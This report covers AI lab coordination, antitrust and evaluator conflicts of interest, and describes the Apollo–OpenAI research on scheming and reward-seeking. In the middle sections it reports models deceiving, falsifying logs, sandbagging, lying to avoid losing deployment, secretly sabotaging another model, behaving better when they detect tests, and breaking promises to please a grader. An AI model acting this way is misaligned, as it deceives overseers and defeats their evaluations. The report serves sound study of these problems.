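In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a broader proposal in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and agree on limits not to cross until monitoring has improved. He published OpenAI's measurements although they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing them gives rivals some of the information that OpenAI would like from them. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

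The proposal is still far from a working standard. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify the milestone that monitoring must reach or who would verify it. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is a serious problem for a common limit, because a company could appear to be below it merely because it measures differently.

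### Trade secrets and terms of service

Employees who want to share research may not know what they are allowed to disclose. In late 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the monitorability paper's lead authors, and a public post that thezvi quotes credits all three with a central part in trying to agree on a standard across labs. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, that their misconduct went beyond this disclosure, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers believe these reasons were a pretext for dismissing them over their safety advocacy.

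The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Until such rules exist, cautious employees will probably share less than the company would permit.

Contracts can also restrict how a rival uses a product that is already on sale. A few weeks after the joint exercise ended, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, citing WIRED, gives the date as 29 July 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms of service by using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product", according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's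 Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* reports that OpenAI described its use of Claude as "industry standard" and said the cutoff was disappointing because OpenAI's own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two accounts differ mainly over the purpose of the testing, which is hard to judge from outside. If OpenAI measures how well Claude writes code, it could use the result both to assess the risks of coding agents and to set a target score for GPT-5. Under its exception for safety work, Anthropic decides which uses qualify. A binding contract, like the one the two companies reportedly discussed in 2026, could specify the permitted uses in advance.

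### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. In a 2014 policy statement, the two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained how this applies to sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they considered properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack or ways to defend against it, unlikely to cause concern. They distinguished these from exchanges of information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

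A developer that sends its rivals a jailbreak and a way to block it probably doesn't violate antitrust law. If each recipient then independently decides to delay a release, that is also very different from an agreement to delay. But if the developers promise one another that nobody will release a model before March, they are jointly limiting output, and a safety motive does not automatically make that lawful. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that authorities or private plaintiffs could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing statutory protections only partly cover such an agreement.

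A common release threshold is harder to classify. Companies could use the same test but make their own release decisions, or they could agree to hold back any model that fails it. The second arrangement looks more like a limit on output, even if the test is good. The authorities' general guidance on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but they withdrew it in December 2024 and had not replaced it by July 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

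Developers also risk private lawsuits. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The allegations are unproven, but they give executives a reason to be careful even when discussing safety in public.

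Developers asked for several kinds of legal help in 2026. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information. A July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Amodei asked for a broader waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies need not wait for an exemption before taking steps to earn public confidence (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

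Competition officials mostly doubted that developers need an exemption from antitrust law to collaborate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Kanter's view seems right for jailbreaks and tests, which Forum members already exchange under legal safeguards. Competition law is therefore a weak excuse for withholding them, though it explains much better why no developer has signed a binding agreement on the pace of development.

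### Do the leaders entrench themselves?

Critics fear that the largest developers could use safety cooperation to keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver could strengthen the largest ones.

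A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it, as aicentral points out. Even in good faith, it may prefer requirements that its own models already meet. A rule that costs every developer the same amount also burdens the smallest ones most. Some members of the Forum also have financial stakes in others. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, although all four are separate members.

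Supporters reply that cooperation can include outsiders and answer to government. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would have a majority-independent board and exempt start-ups and academic systems. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports. Industry leaders also disagree among themselves, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against such a body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

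The critics' case is strongest against joint limits on development and much weaker against sharing tests. When OpenAI publishes a monitorability test, a small competitor can use it for free, even if it could not have built the test itself. A test shared only among the Forum's six members does not help that competitor and may widen the leaders' advantage. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

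## Joint research: the Apollo Research and OpenAI study of scheming

A developer and an outside evaluator can also do research together, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did in a study published on 17 September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deceive people, and then tested how well the training had worked. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the rates the researchers measured are out of date. It is still difficult, as it was for the researchers, to tell a model that has become honest from one that has learned to spot tests, because both can get the same score.

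### Covert actions as a stand-in for scheming

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists three conditions that make scheming possible. The model must have goals that its developer did not intend, pursue them consistently across many situations, and know enough about its circumstances to act on that knowledge. Apollo found no evidence that 2025 models pursued such long-term goals on their own initiative. The researchers therefore counted covert actions, a simpler behavior that OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

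OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. The study counted individual covert actions in scenarios of about five to ten steps, so it could not have detected deception sustained over a long period. A fall in covert actions suggests less short-term deception, but it is only indirect evidence about the long-term scheming that worries Apollo most.

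The researchers built situations in which deception would help a model reach a goal, without ever telling it to deceive anyone. In one, the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. Another tests whether it will claim to have completed an impossible programming task. In a third, o3 reads a transcript of itself sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and has to report whether it did so, after learning that an honest answer would stop its deployment. In rare cases, o3 trusted an assurance that nobody could check its reasoning and gave the false answer.

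The full set had 26 evaluations with more than 180 such scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4 also took covert actions in Apollo's tests.

A model sometimes takes a deceptive-looking action because it is confused, so the researchers read the reasoning behind every flagged run rather than judging it by the model's actions alone. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, recalled that this took about six people several days of full-time work. They counted a run only if the model had written that it meant to deceive. He roughly estimated that a looser standard would double all the rates.

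### How the researchers trained the models

OpenAI developed the training method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from a written specification of what it should and should not do. The specification for this study prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and did not allow the model to justify deception by appealing to a greater good. It required the model to report violations, to assume that something broke the rules if it was unsure, and to refuse the task and tell a human if it could not comply.

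The researchers first gave the model the specification together with a task, and collected its reasoning and actions. They kept only the runs in which it acted honestly and cited the specification. They then trained the model on these runs with the specification removed, so that it had to learn the rules instead of looking them up. In a final round of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, they rewarded only the model's actions. Rewarding its reasoning as well might have taught it to write reasoning that looked good and deceive anyway. Hobbhahn conceded that the earlier step, which selected runs partly by their reasoning, carried some of this risk.

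The training tasks were much narrower than the tests. Each training task included a rule that the model had to break to finish, and the right response was to stop and say so. A model could have earned full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks with an honest solution. Different people built the test scenarios by different methods, and most of the tests concerned other kinds of deception, so a good result could not come from memorising the training tasks.

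OpenAI led most of the model training and supplied most of the infrastructure for it. Apollo built training environments, led the evaluations and analysis, and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Both teams had the training and test data. OpenAI also let Apollo read the hidden chain of thought of o3 and o4-mini, up to a set rate and only for the duration of the project, which Hobbhahn put at about six months.

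### What changed after the training

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models. The figures come from Apollo Research:

| Share of test runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model writes that it is facing an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's internal Chat Deception test uses realistic prompts that might lead ChatGPT to claim, for example, that it has improved a user's code when it has not. Deception on this test fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand the gap. Still, the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how much the training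 would help users.

Some serious failures remained. The trained models occasionally ignored the specification, or cited it and then lied. In very rare cases they misquoted it badly. Hobbhahn described a model reasoning that it should lie because the first principle required lying, although that principle prohibits it.

The researchers also tried to make the anti-scheming training fail. They trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, which it knew only as a name, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the sabotage, and most of what remained was open. In one case the model announced that it would sabotage GPT-5, did so, and then emailed people to tell them. With more effort, the researchers still found secret sabotage. They also had not tried to make this model resist the anti-scheming training, as a real schemer might.

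In another experiment, the researchers gave the trained o4-mini extensive further training in programming. Covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, but the share of runs in which the model cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and the model sometimes reasoned that finishing the task mattered more. A developer that applied the method early and tested the model immediately afterwards would miss this change.

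### Did the models become honest or recognise the tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the training had left o3's tendency to deceive at 13% but taught it to recognise 97% of the tests and behave well in those, it would deceive in 13% of the remaining 3% of runs. That is about 0.4% of all test runs, which matches the rate the researchers found. Outside the tests, o3 would deceive as often as before.

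The researchers could read the models' reasoning, which let them look for signs that the models knew they were being tested. They counted a model as aware in a given run only if it clearly wrote that it was facing a test, for instance of its alignment or honesty. A remark that the situation might be a simulation did not count. By this standard, both models showed awareness more often after the anti-scheming training.

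That alone doesn't show that awareness made the models behave better, so the researchers tested this by editing o3's reasoning. They took runs in which o3 had mentioned a test, removed the mention, and generated new reasoning until no trace of it was left. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Then they inserted a mention of testing into reasoning that had none, and the rate fell from 24% to 18%. These figures are from Hobbhahn's talk, in which he described the first pair as rates of awareness, but they make sense only as rates of covert action.

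Awareness of being tested therefore caused some of o3's good behaviour, but the awareness that the models put into words cannot explain the whole improvement. The share of runs in which they expressed it grew by 2.2 percentage points in o3 and 4.6 in o4-mini, while the rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 and 8.4 points. Even if the model would otherwise have acted covertly in every newly aware run, over four fifths of o3's improvement and nearly half of o4-mini's would remain unexplained. This calculation leaves out runs in which a model recognised a test without writing so, because nobody could count them.

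The strict way of counting covert actions would also miss a model that kept deceiving but no longer wrote down its intention. If this had happened often, a count based on actions alone would have stayed high after the training. Hobbhahn's rough estimate that looser counting would only double the rates suggests that this did not happen often.

Awareness has since become a bigger problem, and anti-scheming training is not the main cause. Apollo found that awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of an OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities. Hobbhahn reported 54% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the strictest measure and said he could no longer trust that model's results. In May 2026, Apollo recorded its highest rate up to then in Meta's Muse Spark.

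Awareness rates are hard to interpret even when evaluators can measure them. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and deceived less in those samples. OpenAI's system card reported this correlation, which looks like evidence that GPT-5 behaves well because it notices the test. Apollo later found that the correlation came from differences between scenarios, with no consistent link within a single scenario. It withdrew the inference, but still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

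A fall in the rate of test awareness is also hard to interpret. Forkast reported that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less. A March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes the same ambiguity in o3. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, its misbehaviour in the log-falsification scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its written reasoning about rewards and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The two researchers who wrote the post, both of whom had worked on the 2025 study, could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down.

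### Measuring what a model does to please its grader

In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI published a method that relies less on written reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what the developer wants or what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to separate them.

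The researchers did this by changing the model's beliefs. A language model wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers that treated an invented fact as true, and the researchers trained copies of the tested model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. The researchers also found that the documents had to describe two conflicting preferences, because models that read about only one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it.

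Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that they needed the tool to finish. The researchers measured reward-seeking as how often the model broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, minus how often it did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint of o3's capabilities training, the two rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early checkpoint, they were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. This suggests that ordinary training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward.

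The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided increasingly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, averaged over 14 evaluations. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party and tried to identify that party from the models' behaviour. This mostly worked, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They may be right, but evaluators could not rely on the same explanation for an unfamiliar model, because they would not know the correct answer in advance. A better check came from Redwood Research, which supplied two models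 that its training had taught to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for one model without that training and 86 with it. For the other model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had not undergone safety training, so the result does not show that the released o3 behaved this way. The researchers also did not report testing the models they had trained in 2025 to avoid scheming. That would be a natural next step, because it would help show whether those models had become honest or had learned what a grader wants.

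Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the training run as well as the finished model, including how the developer reacted to warning signs. A scheming model could pass every test of the finished product if it schemed only when it was unlikely to be caught and people could not follow its reasoning, but an earlier checkpoint might still reveal the scheming. If a developer responds to alarming reasoning by training on examples of nicer reasoning, and does so often enough, the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide what it thinks.

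### What the partnership made possible and what it cost

An outside group with an ordinary account could have run many of the 2025 scenarios on the public o3, but it could not have retrained the model to test a remedy. It also could not have read the hidden reasoning, as Anthropic found when it tested OpenAI's models that summer. Without that reasoning, Apollo would have struggled to distinguish lies from mistakes and could not have run the experiment on awareness. The 2026 study required even more help from OpenAI. For the tests of programming style alone, the researchers trained 144 models, 36 from each of four o3 checkpoints, and an OpenAI employee did most of that work.

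Access to the models' reasoning did not fully explain their behavior. Hobbhahn said that o3 used words such as "vantage" and "disclaim" in ways that nobody could fully explain, and that the longest transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. When the late checkpoint began some tasks by searching for the grader's files, he could only guess why, because he did not know how OpenAI had set up that training run. Although Apollo was a partner in the study, it knew much less than OpenAI about the models.

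The collaboration also had drawbacks. OpenAI controlled the models and how long Apollo could see their reasoning, and the study examined OpenAI's preferred technique without comparing it with another company's. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because they cannot retrain o3. OpenAI also obtained the test scenarios, which makes them less useful for judging its later models. A developer that has the scenarios can train its models to do well on them, perhaps unintentionally if its staff use the results to choose between versions of a model.

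### Research partner and examiner

A research partner helps a developer understand or fix a problem. It shares its tests because the developer needs them, and it shares in the credit if the fix works. An examiner judges a model for people who have to rely on the verdict, so it should have no part in making the model and should keep at least some of its tests secret.

As a research partner in the 2025 study, Apollo helped build the training and then led the evaluation of the results. Researchers normally test their own ideas, and readers make allowances for that, but it would be a mistake to cite the 0.4% as an outside evaluator's finding about o3.

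Apollo was also assessing OpenAI's models for their system cards during the same period. It dates its assessment of GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, about six weeks before the study appeared. The assessment used 26 evaluations, apparently ones that both teams already had, since OpenAI's announcement of the study refers readers to the GPT-5 system card for updated results. Apollo has assessed six more OpenAI models since the study, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. The joint paper on reward-seeking, with six authors from Apollo and two from OpenAI, came out twelve days later.

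This overlap could affect an assessment even if nobody intends it to. If OpenAI trains a new model with a method related to the one in the study, a bad result would also reflect badly on Apollo's earlier work. This risk is hard to judge because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it would use the anti-scheming training in its products. Apollo might also overlook a form of deception in an assessment for the same reason it left that form out of the training.

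Apollo's published findings are weak evidence that it favours OpenAI. Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the models it compared them with, while its findings on other companies' models were often harsher. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of sandbagging. But Apollo has also reported unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models. It reported that o1 used scheming as a strategy, that GPT-5 deceived in some scenarios, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly perfect at tasks that test the ability to sabotage AI research. Differences between the models could also explain why some findings were harsher than others.

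Apollo's defenders can point to how openly it reported the study's weaknesses. It concluded that the training was not sufficient for future models and that awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement. The 2026 paper was unflattering to OpenAI, since it traced reward-seeking to the company's own training. Apollo and OpenAI also released the 2025 paper with a sample of full transcripts, so outsiders can judge whether an alleged lie was one. Outsiders cannot confirm the overall rates from a sample, but they can criticise the researchers' judgement.

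The best argument for combining the roles is that evaluators need experience. Apollo Research argues that they cannot develop methods for examining training runs without seeing some, while developers hesitate to admit outsiders who lack that expertise. It proposes starting with small joint projects and increasing access gradually. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it intends to carry out the assessments itself. Its later assessment inside OpenAI was a step in that direction. The argument is still sound, but it only supports joint work on methods, which does not require the evaluator to share every test. Apollo could keep one set of scenarios out of all joint projects and use it only for system cards. OpenAI could still improve its models with the shared scenarios, and a good result on the withheld ones would be more convincing.

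## Conflicts of interest: who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose depending on its findings. Apollo had one at OpenAI because it was both research partner and examiner. An evaluator with a conflict can still act properly and get everything right.

Suppose a developer pays a consultant $200,000 to test whether a model can help people break into computers, and she hopes to get the same contract next year. She has a conflict of interest from the day she signs. If she gives the model the benefit of the doubt in most borderline cases, perhaps without realising it, her results are biased. If she deletes the worst transcripts, she commits misconduct. Bias can also arise without a conflict of interest, for example when a badly written scoring program skews the results.

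Outsiders can often identify a conflict of interest from a contract or a list of donors. To show bias, they need a second measurement to compare with the first, and to show misconduct, they need evidence of what the evaluator knew. A conflict of interest therefore does not prove that a report is wrong.

A developer has the clearest conflict of interest when it tests its own model. In *Independent Evaluations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, judged such tests unlikely to be sufficient. The agency also warned that pressure to open internal tests to outside scrutiny could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. An outside evaluator avoids the developer's conflict only to the extent that it does not depend on the developer.

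### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

A fee that depends on the result gives an evaluator a direct reason to please the developer. A flat fee removes that reason, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. If a critical report would lower a consultant's chance of renewing a $200,000 contract from 80% to 50%, writing it would cost her an expected $60,000.

Free use of a model has a similar effect. Evaluators may have to run a model thousands of times. If the developer waives the charge, they don't have to raise the money themselves, but the developer can later end the waiver.

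Even an evaluator that funds itself needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. Its reports attract readers and donors partly because they cover models that few others have seen, so losing access could hurt it more than losing a fee. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said companies had given it non-public access and computing credits, but it did not yet have formal arrangements for evaluating their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

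An evaluator may also do other business with the developer, such as helping customers install the developer's products. The income from that business can be much larger than the evaluation fee.

An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest that the organisation itself does not have. A researcher may still hold shares from an earlier job at the company whose models she is testing, or she may hope to work there next. Shares are easier to declare than hopes of a future job, especially before she has applied for one. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the field is based partly on this movement of staff between evaluators and the industry. The movement also helps evaluators, because people who have trained models at a developer know where to look for problems.

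Bak-Coleman also objects to the donors that evaluators share with the AI industry. The evaluator knows whose money is at stake even if such a donor never mentions a particular report. Evaluators that rely on donors can also have a reason to be too harsh. Some people give to AI safety organisations because they fear a catastrophe, and a long run of reassuring findings might persuade them to spend their money elsewhere.

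### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

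The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost an estimated 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

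The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from funds raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, or backchecks, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

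Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. These backchecks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts little attention. The pattern was very clear for particles in chimney smoke:

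| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules made auditors 81% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

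The plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Part of the difference in average pollution came from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

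Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the accuracy pay had its own effect, but the comparison is over time, not between randomly assigned groups. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work.

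### What the trial can tell us about AI evaluation

AI evaluators that developers choose and pay have the same basic incentive as the auditors in Gujarat. They can win work by becoming known as lenient, or by charging less and testing less. The trial also gives reason to doubt that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence are enough, because Gujarat's auditors reported false readings despite all three.

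There is similar though weaker evidence from credit rating, which requires more judgement than reading a pollution meter and so may be a closer comparison to evaluating an AI model. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

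Backchecks would be much harder to copy. Two competent people who measure emissions from the same chimney within a few days should get similar numbers. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring scheming, and a second team that reran Apollo's scenarios could repeat Apollo's mistakes. Backchecks would work better for capability tests. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into 12 of 100 test networks, another team can rerun the test with the same version of the model and the same networks.

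Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because 42 audit firms did largely interchangeable work. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. A lottery might assign SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, to test a model for deception.

Honest reports may also have less effect in AI, because a developer usually decides for itself what to do about a bad result. In Gujarat, about one in ten of the plants had its utilities disconnected in the year before the trial, so the owners had good reason to fear an accurate reading.

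The trial studied cash fees, not donations, free tokens or the hope of access to the next model, so it is only weak evidence about an evaluator that takes no fees.

### METR lives on donations and Apollo charges fees

METR took no payment for its August 2026 investigation of the hacking incident at OpenAI. It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Nearly all of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The donors METR names include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AISI, which also tests models.

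METR's income has grown quickly. It expected about $17 million from a single joint grant, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. With that much money, METR can afford to reject bad terms from a developer. Its *Why donate?* adds that support from a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent. The page is a fundraising appeal, but the reasoning is sound if METR can afford to lose any single donor.

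METR now refuses all gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It was once open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

Some dependence remains. METR describes the free tokens it gets from developers as "significant" but does not put a value on them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses direct payment, but a donor can have a large stake in Anthropic without working there. Outsiders may also be unable to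 check every tie. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with labs into six levels of confidentiality and makes only the lowest level public.

There is good evidence that METR is willing to publish bad news about the developers it evaluates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In May 2026, it then published its conclusion that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The finding is weaker evidence of how METR would treat bad news about a single company, because a finding about four rivals at once puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

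Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy evaluation industry must compensate evaluators fairly. It refuses any work for which the pay depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars employees from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

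Those rules address bonuses for favourable findings, gifts and shareholdings, but evaluators can still hope for another contract. Apollo's published norms do not include fee amounts, but if its fees were proportional to the number of rounds of system-card testing it lists, losing OpenAI as a client would cost it three quarters of its income from this work. The published rules also do not mention staff who hope to join a company they are testing.

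### Accenture evaluates Claude and helps to sell it

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

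Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It said publicly that the work was too urgent to wait, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it is awkward to pay an evaluator while announcing that evaluators should not be funded this way.

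The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty published a serious fault in Claude, some of Accenture's clients might hesitate to install it, and another part of Accenture would lose business. This conflict would remain even if a government paid for all of Faculty's work.

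Accenture's other alliances reduce the pressure somewhat. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. It could therefore offer worried clients OpenAI's models instead. But a finding that made companies wary of AI agents in general would hurt both partnerships. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Anthropic deal leaves Accenture free to evaluate other developers. Accenture would have much the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

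In their open letter, published on the same day as the deal, the evaluators asked that those embedded with a developer have no other significant business with it. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. NPR found that neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred the reporters to the press releases.

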